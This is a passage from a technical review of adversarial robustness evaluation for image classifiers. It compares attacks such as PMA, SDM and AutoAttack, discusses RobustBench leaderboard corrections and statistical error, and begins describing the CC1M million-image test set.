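Xie and colleagues then paired PMA with one other attack at a time on the ten CIFAR-10 models. Adding PGD with cross-entropy lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.03 points, which is unsurprising because PMA already begins with cross-entropy. Adding multi-targeted APGD with the DLR loss had the largest effect, lowering robust accuracy by 0.05 to 0.23 points on the nine ordinary models and by 0.52 points on the mixed classifier.

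They suggest that PMA and multi-targeted APGD search in the most distinct directions. The comparison can't establish this, because the targeted attack uses nine runs of 100 steps and most of the other attacks paired with PMA use one. On the mixed classifier, though, a different loss seems to matter more than extra computation. PGD with alternating losses lowered the classifier's robust accuracy by 0.47 points, almost as much as the targeted attack, with a ninth of the steps.

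Finally, they ran PMA and 16 other attacks in sequence. The others were eight versions of PGD and APGD with established losses, PGD and APGD with the probability margin, three multi-targeted versions of APGD, Margin Decomposition, PGD with alternating losses, and FAB. The table shows robust accuracy in percent for five of the ten models. Peng, Wang, Rebuffi and Huang each published their model with colleagues.

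| Model | PGD, cross-entropy | PMA | AutoAttack | PMA and multi-targeted APGD | All 17 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng | 73.98 | 71.10 | 71.10 | 71.05 | 71.00 |
| Wang, larger model | 73.60 | 70.67 | 70.70 | 70.61 | 70.56 |
| Mixed classifier | 74.96 | 68.43 | 68.06 | 67.91 | 67.07 |
| Rebuffi | 69.56 | 66.80 | 66.59 | 66.57 | 66.52 |
| Huang | 67.93 | 65.87 | 65.78 | 65.73 | 65.68 |

On the nine ordinary models, adding the 16 other attacks reduced PMA's robust accuracy estimate by only 0.10 to 0.28 percentage points, or 10 to 28 of the 10,000 test pictures. Most of that drop came from the first four attacks added: PGD, APGD and multi-targeted APGD with the probability margin, then Margin Decomposition. The other twelve together removed at most 0.05 points on any model. FAB, added last, caused no new misclassifications on any model.

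On the mixed classifier, the extra attacks lowered robust accuracy by 1.36 points, from 68.43% to 67.07%. Xie and colleagues conclude that the difference between 17 attacks and a single one is within 1% on these models. That is true when the 17 attacks are compared with AutoAttack, where the difference is at most 0.99 points, but not when they are compared with PMA alone.

All 17 attacks use gradients, and Square, which doesn't, is not among them. An image would still count as robust if misleading gradients made all 17 fail on it. The small gains late in the sequence are therefore weaker evidence than one might expect from 17 attacks that few vulnerable images remain.

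### The mixed classifier

The mixed classifier ranks first among the ten CIFAR-10 models under PGD with cross-entropy, third under AutoAttack, and fifth under the 17 attacks. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* to avoid the loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures that adversarial training usually causes.

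Their classifier combines a standard network, which is accurate on unaltered pictures but easy to attack, with a robust one. It takes a weighted average of the two networks' probabilities for each class $i$:

$$p_i(x) = (1 - \alpha(x))\, p_i^{\text{std}}(x) + \alpha(x)\, p_i^{\text{rob}}(x)$$

A third network, the mixing network, sets the weight $\alpha(x)$ for each picture. Bai and colleagues adapted it from a detector of adversarial examples and trained it on attacked pictures, so that it can give the robust network more weight when a picture looks altered. The method relies on the robust network being more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. The standard network can then correct the robust network's low-confidence mistakes on unaltered pictures, and the robust network's confident correct answers can outweigh the standard network's errors on attacked ones.

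The CIFAR-10 version classifies 95.23% of unaltered pictures correctly, the highest share among the ten models. On CIFAR-100, Bai and colleagues report 85.21% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 38.72% under AutoAttack. Their model was ten points more accurate on unaltered pictures than any model then on the leaderboard, and it ranked second in robustness.

The structure suggests why cross-entropy does so badly. In an invented example, the correct class is "cat" and $\alpha$ is 0.8. The attacked robust network gives cat a probability of 0.45, dog 0.40 and truck almost none, and the attack has driven the standard network's probability for cat to zero. If the standard network gives truck 0.99, the mixed probabilities are 0.36 for cat, 0.32 for dog and 0.20 for truck, so the classifier is still right. If it gives dog 0.99 instead, the mixed probability for dog rises to 0.52 and the classifier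 is wrong. Cross-entropy is the same in both cases because it depends only on the probability of cat, which is 0.36 in both. Maximizing it therefore doesn't favor pushing the two networks towards the same wrong class, whereas maximizing a margin loss does.

This explanation fits the results, although neither group of researchers tested it. Replacing cross-entropy with the logit margin in PGD lowered the mixed classifier's robust accuracy from 74.96% to 69.52%. The ImageNet mixed classifier comes from a later method by Bai and others. Even PGD with MIFPE, the rescaled version of cross-entropy, left its robust accuracy at 62.53%, compared with 58.65% for PMA. On the other ten ImageNet models, this attack was within 0.4 points of PMA.

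The mixing network may explain why additional attacks kept helping. Bai and colleagues found it robust against the types of attack it was trained on, which included a version of AutoAttack adapted to the whole system. They also cite earlier evidence that such detectors can fail on types of attack they weren't trained on. The mixing network might therefore handle pictures less well when they come from an attack with an unfamiliar loss or step schedule. Of the 16 attacks added to the first in the sequence, twelve broke at least one new picture on this classifier. Two of the larger late gains were 0.14 points from PGD with alternating losses and 0.08 from a targeted version of APGD. Since robust accuracy was still falling near the end, the true value may be well below 67.07%.

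### Choosing the members automatically

Researchers had tried to automate the choice of attacks long before the sequence of 17 attacks. In 2021 Mao and colleagues published Composite Adversarial Attack (CAA), which uses an evolutionary search to find a chain of attacks with a high success rate and few steps. Each attack in the chain starts from the image that the previous one produced. The search returns several chains with different trade-offs between success rate and number of steps, and the user has to choose one.

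Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, used a simpler method called AutoAE. Its attacks run separately, as in AutoAttack. AutoAE starts with an empty ensemble $A$ and repeatedly adds the attack $a$ and number of steps $t$ that give the largest gain per step:

$$\frac{Q(A \cup \{(a, t)\}) - Q(A)}{t}$$

Here $Q$ is the share of correctly classified training pictures that the ensemble breaks. An attack that breaks 30 new pictures in 100 steps would join the ensemble before one that breaks 90 in 900, since it breaks 0.3 new pictures per step instead of 0.1.

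This greedy choice works because attacks have diminishing returns. If an attack breaks new images when added to a large ensemble, it would also have newly broken those images when added to a smaller part of that ensemble. From this, Liu, Peng and Tang prove that AutoAE's success rate is at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible for the same number of steps. The guarantee covers only the attacks in the pool and the network used to build the ensemble.

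AutoAE's ensemble for per-pixel limits has four members, including APGD with cross-entropy, APGD with DLR and a MultiTargeted attack. It was built using an older adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with a maximum of 1,000 steps. This ensemble and a second one, for limits on the perturbation's overall length, were applied unchanged to 45 leading defences. In 29 cases, the measured robust accuracy was lower than the best figure known at the time. The improvements were small. On the ten highest-ranked CIFAR-10 defences with a per-pixel limit, robust accuracy under AutoAE was 0.01 to 0.09 percentage points lower than under AutoAttack.

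Adaptive Auto Attack, also from 2022, aims to speed up the evaluation by adapting the attack's starting directions and discarding some images during the evaluation. Xie and colleagues report that PMA was stronger than Adaptive Auto Attack on all seven CIFAR-10 models they tested when each attack had 100 steps. Their results table gives identical Adaptive Auto Attack figures for two of the seven models, so at least one is probably a copying error.

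### Running times

Xie and colleagues timed the attacks on one ImageNet model, a Swin-B transformer, using a single NVIDIA RTX 3090 graphics card. PMA took 718 seconds, or 3.2% of the 22,328 seconds AutoAttack took. PGD with cross-entropy took 766 seconds, so PMA produced a stronger result in slightly less time.

Their count of 4,900 steps for AutoAttack is harder to accept, and they give no breakdown. Croce and Hein's settings add up to 1,900 steps (100 for APGD-CE, 900 for targeted APGD and 900 for targeted FAB), or 6,900 if Square's 5,000 queries are included. The measured times are a better guide to the attacks' relative compute than the step counts.

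Xie and colleagues recommend that future evaluations use PMA+, which combines PMA with multi-targeted APGD. On all 29 models, PMA+ gave a robust accuracy 0.02 to 0.15 points lower than AutoAttack did, in about a quarter of the time. That time is plausible because PMA+ uses 100 steps for PMA and 900 for the targeted attack. This makes 2,000 passes for an image that survives, or 21% of AutoAttack's 9,700.

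AutoAttack's two APGD attacks also use 2,000 passes, so PMA+ saves time by leaving out FAB and Square. Melis and colleagues had found that omitting those two attacks changed robust accuracy by at most 0.1 points on ordinary robust networks. Xie and colleagues compare PMA+ only with the full AutoAttack, not with the two APGD attacks alone, so their comparison doesn't show how much PMA itself contributes. PMA+ also lacks Square's protection against misleading gradients.

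### Sequential Difference Maximization

Liu and colleagues, a different group from AutoAE's, published Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM) in May 2026. Like PMA, SDM tries to maximize $p_{\max} - p_y$. They argue that maximizing this difference directly tends to trap an attack at a local maximum, because lowering the correct class's probability and raising that of its strongest rival are only partly the same task. SDM therefore uses a series of losses to reach this objective.

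An SDM run consists of cycles, each with five stages. The first stage lowers the probability of the correct class by climbing $-p_y$, which again means taking cross-entropy steps. Each later stage $n$ uses a ratio that Liu and colleagues call the Directional Probability Difference Ratio. While the network is still right, their formula simplifies to

$$L^{(n)} = \frac{p_{\max} - p_y}{p_{\max} - p_{(n)} + \zeta}$$

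where $p_{(n)}$ is the $n$-th highest probability and $\zeta = 10^{-10}$ prevents division by zero. The loss resembles DLR, with probabilities in place of logits and a denominator that changes from stage to stage.

In stage 2, $p_{(2)}$ is the probability of the strongest wrong class, so the denominator is $\zeta$. Dividing by a constant doesn't change the signs of the gradient, so the stage increases the probability margin, like the second stage of PMA. The later stages also push down the third-, fourth- and fifth-highest probabilities in turn, so that more probability goes to the strongest wrong class.

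In the failed attempt from the ten-class example, the stage 3 loss is −0.100 / 0.104, or about −0.96. If each probability could change by itself, raising the strongest wrong class's probability would increase the loss about twice as much as lowering the correct class's by the same amount. Lowering the third-highest probability would increase the loss almost as much as lowering the correct class's. This weighting counteracts cross-entropy's tendency to spread the lost probability over many classes.

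A 100-step attack has two cycles with ten steps in each stage, and a 500-step attack has four cycles with 25 steps in each stage. Each cycle continues from the image that the previous cycle produced. Liu and colleagues chose these divisions by experiment, partly on the same networks they later used for comparison. With only ten steps, the average success rate was 3.4 points higher with five stages of two steps than with two stages of five steps. With 50 steps, the four divisions they tried differed by at most 0.1 points on any network.

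The main comparison covers two architectures, three datasets and four kinds of adversarial training. With a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 500 steps, SDM was stronger than PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack and APGD in all 24 combinations. Its lead over the strongest of the three ranged from 0.68 to 2.90 points. The table gives robust accuracy, in percent, for four ResNet-34 networks trained on CIFAR-10. MART, HAT and LOAT are variants of adversarial training. The last column gives results for AutoAttack with SDM in place of APGD.

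| Training method | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | APGD | SDM | AutoAttack | AutoAttack with SDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 43.45 | 43.72 | 42.72 | 41.21 | 41.30 | 40.98 |
| MART | 51.53 | 46.30 | 50.63 | 45.57 | 44.90 | 44.65 |
| HAT | 53.09 | 49.37 | 52.34 | 47.08 | 46.76 | 46.22 |
| LOAT | 54.90 | 50.72 | 54.04 | 48.96 | 48.61 | 48.20 |

Liu and colleagues emphasise SDM's lead over APGD, which averages 4.2 points on these four networks. However, APGD's results are close to PGD's and, except under standard training, well behind those of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which suggests that the researchers ran APGD with cross-entropy. If so, much of SDM's lead over APGD comes from the already known benefit of a better loss, and its lead over Carlini-Wagner, between 0.73 and 2.51 points here, better measures what SDM adds.

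SDM breaks almost every picture that the weaker gradient attacks break. On the network with standard training, 1.51% of all test pictures were broken by SDM but not by APGD, and SDM's success rate was also 1.51 points higher. APGD therefore broke practically nothing that SDM missed, and the same is true of PGD, so an ensemble of all three would give practically the same robust accuracy as SDM alone. SDM also broke most of the pictures on which PGD reached a high cross-entropy without causing an error. On one ResNet-18, the Carlini-Wagner attack broke 190 pictures that PGD did not, and SDM failed on 20 of them.

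Adding FAB and Square to SDM lowered robust accuracy by a further 0.15 to 0.92 points on eight CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks. The drop was 0.15 and 0.23 points on the two networks with standard adversarial training, and at least 0.76 on the other six. Melis and colleagues had found that FAB and Square added almost nothing on robust networks when run after targeted APGD. SDM doesn't try each wrong class in turn, so AutoAttack's targeted version of FAB may be breaking images that targeted APGD would otherwise have broken.

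The version of AutoAttack with SDM was also stronger than the original on all eight networks, by 0.25 to 0.54 points. AutoAttack therefore overstated the robustness of these networks by at least that much, even though none of them has an unusual defence. For the nine ordinary models in Xie and colleagues' sequence, the corresponding range was 0.07 to 0.18 points.

SDM makes most of its progress early. On the network with standard training, it lowered robust accuracy to 43.13% in ten steps, below the 43.45% that PGD reached after 500. SDM reached 41.66% after 20 steps, 41.35% after 50 and 41.21% after 500. APGD levelled off only after about 500 steps in total, but Liu and colleagues divided its steps among five or ten restarts, so each run was very short when the total was small.

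These results give mixed support to shortened evaluations such as the 40-step one in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*. Most vulnerable images are misclassified early in an SDM attack, but 40 steps may be too few for APGD, which spends its first steps exploring with a large step size.

Larger perturbation budgets reduce SDM's advantage. In Liu and colleagues' own results, APGD is slightly ahead on CIFAR-10 at budgets of 16/255 and above and on CIFAR-100 at 20/255 and above, although they claim that SDM is the strongest attack at every budget. At those budgets, any of the attacks makes the model misclassify almost every image. The attack can often push the correct class's probability below $1/K$, where an error is certain, so it matters less which loss it maximizes.

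The only direct comparison of SDM with AutoAttack on a large ImageNet model used a Swin-L transformer from RobustBench and a budget of 8/255, twice the usual size. Robust accuracy was 32.68% under PGD, 31.95% under APGD, 29.69% under SDM with 100 steps and 29.48% under AutoAttack. The 3.20-point gap between PGD and AutoAttack is within the range that Xie and colleagues found on their ordinary ImageNet models, and SDM came within 0.21 points of AutoAttack. SDM took 3.12 hours on one NVIDIA L40S card, compared with 111.92 hours for AutoAttack.

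Liu and colleagues did not compare SDM with PMA, and the published tests of the two attacks use different networks, budgets and numbers of steps, so we can't tell from them which is stronger. Both attacks begin with cross-entropy steps, then increase a margin between probabilities, and both come within a few tenths of a percentage point of AutoAttack on most ordinary models. SDM's losses also depend on probabilities at every stage, so it could fail in the same way as PMA on a network that gives one class a probability close to 1.

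## Leaderboards for adversarially trained models

Xie and colleagues took their 29 models from the RobustBench leaderboard. Its maintainers use AutoAttack, an ensemble of attacks, as the standard test, so any adversarial examples that AutoAttack fails to find can also distort the ranking.

### How an attack becomes a benchmark

Papers on new defences used to choose their own attacks, budgets and test images, which made their figures hard to compare. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, fixed all three. For per-pixel limits, the budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The maintainers run AutoAttack themselves, independently of the model's designers. The CIFAR test sets have 10,000 pictures each. The ImageNet validation set has 50,000, too many for AutoAttack, so the maintainers drew 5,000 at random and published the list. (Other leaderboards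 cover limits on the overall length of the change, and ordinary damage such as fog, where there is no attacker.)

ImageNet models take images at different resolutions. The maintainers treat resolution as a design choice, like the architecture, and keep the same budget for every model. A higher resolution gives the attacker more pixel values to change, so the attacks are not fully comparable between models.

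A model has to meet three technical conditions:

- Its gradients must in general be non-zero. Rounding the input, for example, makes them zero almost everywhere, and attacks that need no gradients usually do worse than gradient attacks.
- Its output must be deterministic, because randomness changes even the definition of robust accuracy.
- It must not run an optimisation loop when it classifies a picture, because computing a gradient through such a loop is very difficult or very expensive.

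Croce and colleagues argue that the defences these rules exclude often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness, and that no standard attack works well on all of them. They preferred a reliable measurement to an open competition. They admit that this may discourage research on the excluded defences, and say they will relax the rules if a reliable standard test appears. The rules also help AutoAttack's record by excluding the random groups of networks on which it overstated robustness by up to 73 points.

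A new entry needs a public paper and the trained weights, though its designers may ask the maintainers to keep the weights private. The maintainers can temporarily list the designers' own AutoAttack result without the weights, but they mark it as unverified.

Two safeguards deal with models that meet the rules but whose robustness AutoAttack overestimates. The software prints a warning when Square lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below the gradient attacks' result. Croce and colleagues added this warning after Square beat the gradient attacks by more than 10 points on the discontinuous Xiao network. The leaderboard also ranks models by best known robust accuracy, the lowest figure from AutoAttack or any outside evaluation. Anyone can submit an attack, including an adaptive one.

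The maintainers also share many of the models in a common format through the Model Zoo, which had more than 80 models when they described it in 2021. Until then, researchers had mostly tested new attacks on two networks per dataset, Mądry and colleagues' and TRADES, and some attacks may have become tuned to those networks. The two best attacks on record against Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network differed by only 0.03 points, which is a poor basis for choosing between them.

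AutoAttack's random starting points hardly affect its results. Croce and colleagues repeated the evaluation with four random seeds on each of four models, and the standard deviation was at most 0.018 points. When Xie and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the Peng network, they measured a robust accuracy of 71.10%, compared with 71.07% on the leaderboard.

### The standings and the entries that fell

In April 2026, the CIFAR-10 leaderboard on RobustBench had 99 entries. A very large convolutional network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), by Bartoldson and colleagues, ranked first with 73.71%. It was trained with 300 million synthetic images. Mądry and colleagues' network ranked 79th with 44.04%.

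The table lists the first eight entries and two lower ones with large corrections. Accuracies are in percent. MeanSparse adds an operator that suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal values. MixedNUTS is a later mixed classifier by Bai and others.

| Place | Model | Unaltered pictures | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bartoldson, larger model | 93.68 | 73.71 | 73.71 |
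| 2 | MeanSparse on Bartoldson's larger model | 93.60 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| 3 | Bartoldson, smaller model | 93.11 | 71.59 | 71.59 |
| 4 | Peng | 93.27 | 71.07 | 71.07 |
| 5 | Wang, larger model | 93.25 | 70.69 | 70.69 |
| 6 | MixedNUTS | 95.19 | 70.08 | 69.71 |
| 7 | MeanSparse on Peng's model | 93.24 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| 8 | Mixed classifier (adaptive smoothing) | 95.23 | 68.06 | 68.06 |
| 16 | Stable Neural ODE | 93.73 | 71.28 | 64.20 |
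| 94 | k-winners-take-all (Xiao) | 79.28 | 18.50 | 7.40 |

Ranked by AutoAttack alone, the MeanSparse models would be first and third and the Neural ODE model fifth. Each of these three models adds a component to an already robust network. Under AutoAttack, the component appears to improve robustness by 1.0 to 4.7 points, but under a better attack the complete model scores lower than the network it was built on.

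The better attack on MeanSparse was APGD with a smooth approximation of the added operator in the gradient calculation. For the Neural ODE model, it was APGD run on the original network, whose best known figure is 66.56%. The resulting adversarial examples also fooled the complete model, much as happened with Boytsov and colleagues' front ends. Similarly, on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard, MeanSparse seemed to raise the leading network from 42.67% to 44.78%, until the same kind of attack lowered it to 42.25%. These results remove the evidence that the added components help, but they don't prove that the components do harm, because all the figures are upper bounds found with different attacks.

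The warning about Square worked for the Neural ODE and k-winners-take-all entries, which the leaderboard marks as potentially unreliable, but not for the two MeanSparse entries, which it leaves unmarked. The 7.40% for k-winners-take-all comes from one run of APGD with cross-entropy and 30 runs of Square. The maintainers note that Tramèr and colleagues' much lower 0.16% was for a different network with the same defence, which explains some of the disagreement.

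Outside attacks have lowered the robust accuracy of 16 of the 99 CIFAR-10 entries. For 11 of these, the designers had added a MultiTargeted attack to AutoAttack in their own evaluation, which lowered robust accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.13 points. This fits other evidence that AutoAttack is nearly as strong as any known attack on ordinary adversarially trained networks.

The other 83 entries have the same figure in both columns, which may only mean that nobody has submitted a lower one. The older mixed classifier still has 68.06% in both, although Xie and colleagues had lowered it to 67.07% with 17 attacks in 2024.

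A mathematical proof also shows that one entry, a small network trained for verification, has at least 32.24% robust accuracy. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so AutoAttack overstates its robustness by at most 0.40 points. The network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly, which makes it a poor guide to the leading models.

For ImageNet, Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench* page reproduces the project's documentation from spring 2025. The Swin family of networks is based on transformers and the ConvNeXt family on convolutions. L marks a large version.

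| Place | Model | Unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MIMIR, Swin-L | 78.62 | 59.68 |
| 2 | Liu (2023), Swin-L | 78.92 | 59.56 |
| 3 | MeanSparse on Liu's Swin-L | 78.80 | 58.92 |
| 4 | MixedNUTS | 81.48 | 58.50 |
| 5 | Liu (2023), ConvNeXt-L | 78.02 | 58.48 |

MeanSparse lost its lead here too. Its designers had reported a record 59.64% under AutoAttack, 0.72 points above the figure in the table.

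### Which differences are large enough to read

The test pictures are a sample, and another sample would give a slightly different result. If a model's robust accuracy under an attack is $p$ and the sample has $n$ pictures, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error is about 0.46 points for an accuracy of 70% on 10,000 images, and about 0.70 points for 57% on 5,000 ImageNet images. A range of two standard errors on either side would include the true value about 95% of the time, so the ImageNet figure could easily be a point too high or too low.

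Robust accuracy estimates from small samples can be very inaccurate. A tutorial in RobustBench's documentation runs a shortened AutoAttack on 50 CIFAR-10 images and reports 52% robust accuracy for the Carmon network, compared with 59.53% under the complete ensemble on the full test set. The shortened attack is weaker and should give a higher figure, but the standard error with 50 images is 6.9 points, more than enough to hide that effect.

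If two models have about 70% robust accuracy on separate samples of 10,000 pictures, the standard error of the difference is about 0.65 points, because both samples vary. Comparing two attacks on the same model and pictures is much more precise. Most pictures are either broken by both attacks or by neither, and these cancel out. Let $b$ be the number of pictures that only the first attack breaks and $c$ the number that only the second breaks. The difference between the attacks is $(b-c)/n$, with a standard error of

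$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures in the SDM paper's comparison, PGD broke 184 (1.84%) that the Carlini-Wagner attack did not, and Carlini-Wagner broke 157 (1.57%) that PGD did not. PGD's lead is 0.27 points with a standard error of 0.18, so PGD might not be the stronger attack on other pictures from the same source. Adding Carlini-Wagner to PGD lowers robust accuracy by 1.57 points with a standard error of 0.12, so the benefit of combining the attacks is much more certain than which one is stronger. If each comparison had used separate samples of pictures, its standard error would have been 0.70 points.

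Models on a leaderboard are also tested on the same pictures, so in principle they allow paired comparisons. But a paired comparison requires the number of pictures on which exactly one of the two models fails, and the leaderboard gives only totals. Bartoldson and colleagues' larger model leads its MeanSparse version by 0.61 points. If exactly one of the models fails on 500 pictures, the standard error is 0.22 points and the lead is fairly clear. If the number is 1,500, the standard error is 0.39 points and the lead could be due to chance.

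Some gaps are too small to establish a ranking under any realistic assumption. On ImageNet, the first two models are six pictures apart, and the fourth and fifth are one picture apart. Even if the top two models had different outcomes on only 2% of the pictures, the standard error of the gap would be 0.20 points, which is larger than the 0.12-point lead. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the first model leads the third by 2.12 points, which would be convincing even if the models had been tested on separate samples.

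Sampling error doesn't matter if the question is only how many of these 10,000 pictures an attack can break. The attack's own error remains in either case and can be much larger. The 3.14-point correction to one MeanSparse entry is almost seven times the standard error.

Small differences can also have other causes. Seven CIFAR-10 entries use a budget of 0.031, or about 7.9/255, and different versions of the standard software changed accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images by up to 0.16 points.

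### Comparisons that vary something else

RobustBench fixes one budget per dataset, so it can't show how two models compare at other budgets. Durgule's two adversarially trained networks differed by about two points at one budget and 60 at twice that. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020), by Dong and colleagues, plots accuracy against budget for many attacks.

Dong and colleagues use binary search to find these curves. If an attack succeeds on a picture at 8 grey levels but not at 4, they try 6 next, and continue until they know the smallest successful budget closely enough. The robust accuracy at any budget is the share of correctly classified pictures that need a larger budget. Their white-box attacks ran for only 20 steps at each budget, so the curves may overstate robust accuracy at every budget.

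They tested eight CIFAR-10 models and eight ImageNet models, including defences based on JPEG compression and on random changes to the input. RobustBench's rules would exclude most of these defences. Croce and colleagues object that the comparison left out some of the best defences and attacks then available, and that a few of its figures were higher than those in the original papers. A curve showing accuracy at different perturbation budgets gives more information than a single accuracy figure, but only if the attack is strong at every budget.

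Other comparisons concentrate on architecture. *RobustART* (2021) trains ImageNet architectures with the same settings, so that differences in training don't affect the ranking. None of the five architectures that are most accurate on unaltered images is among the five most robust under AutoAttack. The top two under AutoAttack, ViTAE-S and ViT-B/32, swap places under *RobustART*'s measure of worst-case adversarial noise, so the choice of attacks can affect the order even when training is the same. *Exploring the Relationship Between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2023) compares 20 adversarially trained architectures on CIFAR-10 and a small part of ImageNet, with three kinds of limit on the attacker.

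*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) examines both architecture and training on ImageNet. Four of its models are on RobustBench. Moving from the base to the large model raises robust accuracy from 56.16% to 59.56% for Swin and from 55.82% to 58.48% for ConvNeXt. At equal size, Swin leads by only 0.34 points for the base models and 1.08 for the large ones. The benefit of size is clear, but Swin's lead is within about one standard error if the results are treated as separate samples. Image-by-image results might settle whether Swin is more robust than ConvNeXt.

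OODRobustBench instead varies the test images, evaluating 706 models on many kinds of shift from the original dataset. Croce and colleagues had found that models with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also tended to do better on three shifted versions of it. OODRobustBench considers that evidence too narrow because it came from 39 models with similar architectures.

AutoAttack's running time is a serious problem for comparisons of this size. Evaluating one CIFAR-10 network took Croce and colleagues 11.8 hours on a single graphics card. At that rate, evaluating 706 models would take almost a year for each version of the test set.

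### What scaling studies need from an evaluation

The rise from 44% to over 70% on CIFAR-10 took a great deal of computation. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* notes that the best models are often very large and trained by industrial laboratories with large budgets, and asks how much more robust additional computation can make them. Its scaling laws relate robustness to the amount of computation, so researchers can extrapolate to models nobody has trained. Bartoldson and colleagues fit similar laws for model size, dataset size and the quality of synthetic data, and found that earlier leading methods had used more computation than necessary for the robustness they reached.

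Extrapolating robust accuracy to larger models requires an attack whose error stays about the same as models grow. Suppose three models of increasing size have true robust accuracies of 60%, 63% and 66%. An attack that overstates each by one point still shows a gain of three points per step. If an attack instead overstates them by 1, 1.5 and 2 points, the gain appears to be 3.5 points per step, and a forecast ten steps ahead adds another five points of error.

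A strong single attack might be good enough for a leaderboard. PMA was within 0.4 points of AutoAttack on all of Xie and colleagues' models, while the gap between PGD with cross-entropy and AutoAttack varied by almost a point even among their ordinary CIFAR-10 models. But nobody can directly check whether AutoAttack's own error grows with model size.

More robust models also take longer to evaluate. Bartoldson and colleagues' larger model withstands AutoAttack on 7,371 images. At about 9,700 passes per image, these alone require more than 71 million passes through a very large network.

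In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), Wang and colleagues trained giant models on web-scale data and reported beating the previous ImageNet record under AutoAttack by more than 11 points, a gain too large for sampling error to explain. Their models are not among the 30 in the shared collection's ImageNet table, so the table's top entry may not be the highest published result.

Bartoldson and colleagues also question what a perfect score would mean, because people correctly classified only about 90% of the images that AutoAttack had altered. They attribute the errors to images that no longer fit their original label. RobustBench's budgets are supposed to be small enough to prevent this. If an altered image really shows a different class, the benchmark counts a model's correct answer as a mistake.

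This complicates the usual reading of robust accuracy as an upper bound. It is still an upper bound on the share of images for which the answer never changes within the budget, but it could understate how often the model is right about what an image shows. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that attacks should produce only images that keep their original label, but that would require a reliable automated way to identify them.

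### Objections to the benchmark

Lorenz and colleagues argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) that AutoAttack's perturbations at 8/255 are unrealistically strong, since simple detectors and human observers can spot them almost every time. They add that other attacks succeed about as often and are harder to detect, and that results on small CIFAR-10 images do not carry over well to larger ones.

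The first objection is a strong reason to doubt that these exact images would get past a monitored system. It is a weaker criticism of the measurement, because AutoAttack is designed to fool only the classifier, not a detector. An attacker who knows about the detector can try to fool both, as Tramèr and colleagues did with one of the thirteen defences they studied.

The leaderboards support the second objection. Peng and colleagues' method beats a large XCiT transformer by 13.5 points on CIFAR-10, but by only 1.3 points on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 comparison also reflects training on 50 million synthetic images, so image size is not the only difference. Still, the ImageNet ranking is the better guide for choosing a method for large photographs. Croce and colleagues warn that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in real use, where attackers may not keep to per-pixel limits.

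A different problem concerns attackers who can't see inside the model. Tests from December 2024 found that the order under AutoAttack need not hold under black-box attacks. Croce and Hein's earlier results contain a clear example. One of Wang and Zhang's two networks has 66.77% robust accuracy under Square, slightly above the Carmon network's 66.63%. Under AutoAttack it has only 26.93%, compared with 59.53% for the Carmon network. (RobustBench lists Wang and Zhang's other network, which has 29.35%.)

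RobustBench's maintainers chose white-box evaluation because they want to know how many adversarial examples exist, including those that a particular black-box attack has trouble finding. A better search could change Square's poor result on the first Wang and Zhang network, so choosing a model based on that result is risky. But someone who faces only black-box attackers would learn more from testing models against black-box attacks than from the AutoAttack ranking.

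AutoAttack also can't rank undefended models, because almost all of them fall to zero accuracy. On RobustBench, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network classifies 94.78% of unaltered pictures correctly and none under attack. An ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 falls from 76.52% to zero. If one undefended model usually fails when pixels change by half a grey level and another when they change by two, both score zero at a budget of eight. Smaller budgets would separate them, as would Dong and colleagues' curves or FAB's estimate of the smallest change that causes an error.

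## Testing on a million images

RobustBench tests each model on 5,000 or 10,000 pictures. Xie and colleagues could test leading ImageNet models on a million because they used PMA, a single attack that needs far less time than AutoAttack. The attack left the models' predictions unchanged much less often on these pictures than on ImageNet's. Xie and colleagues interpret this drop as a gap between small-scale and large-scale evaluation. But the new pictures also differ in kind from ImageNet's, and that difference, rather than the number of pictures, must account for nearly all of the drop.

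### Building CC1M

The million images, called CC1M, come from Conceptual Captions 3 Million (CC3M), a collection of about three million web images with captions. Many of its web addresses have expired and now return only a notice that the image is unavailable. Xie and colleagues removed these notices, then images without meaningful content, such as random icons.

They used local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) to remove unusual images. LID describes how quickly the number of neighbours around a point grows with distance. For evenly spread points, doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours on a line, multiplies it by four on a flat surface and multiplies it by $2^m$ in $m$ dimensions. The distances to a point's neighbours therefore give an estimate of the dimension around it. If $r_1, \dots, r_k$ are the distances to the $k$ nearest neighbours, in increasing order, a common estimate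 is

$$\mathrm{LID}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

A point with four neighbours at distances of 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 has an LID of about 3.5. A point with neighbours at 0.90, 0.95, 0.98 and 1.00 has an LID of about 22.6. The second point's neighbours are all at nearly the same distance and none is close, which is typical of an outlier.

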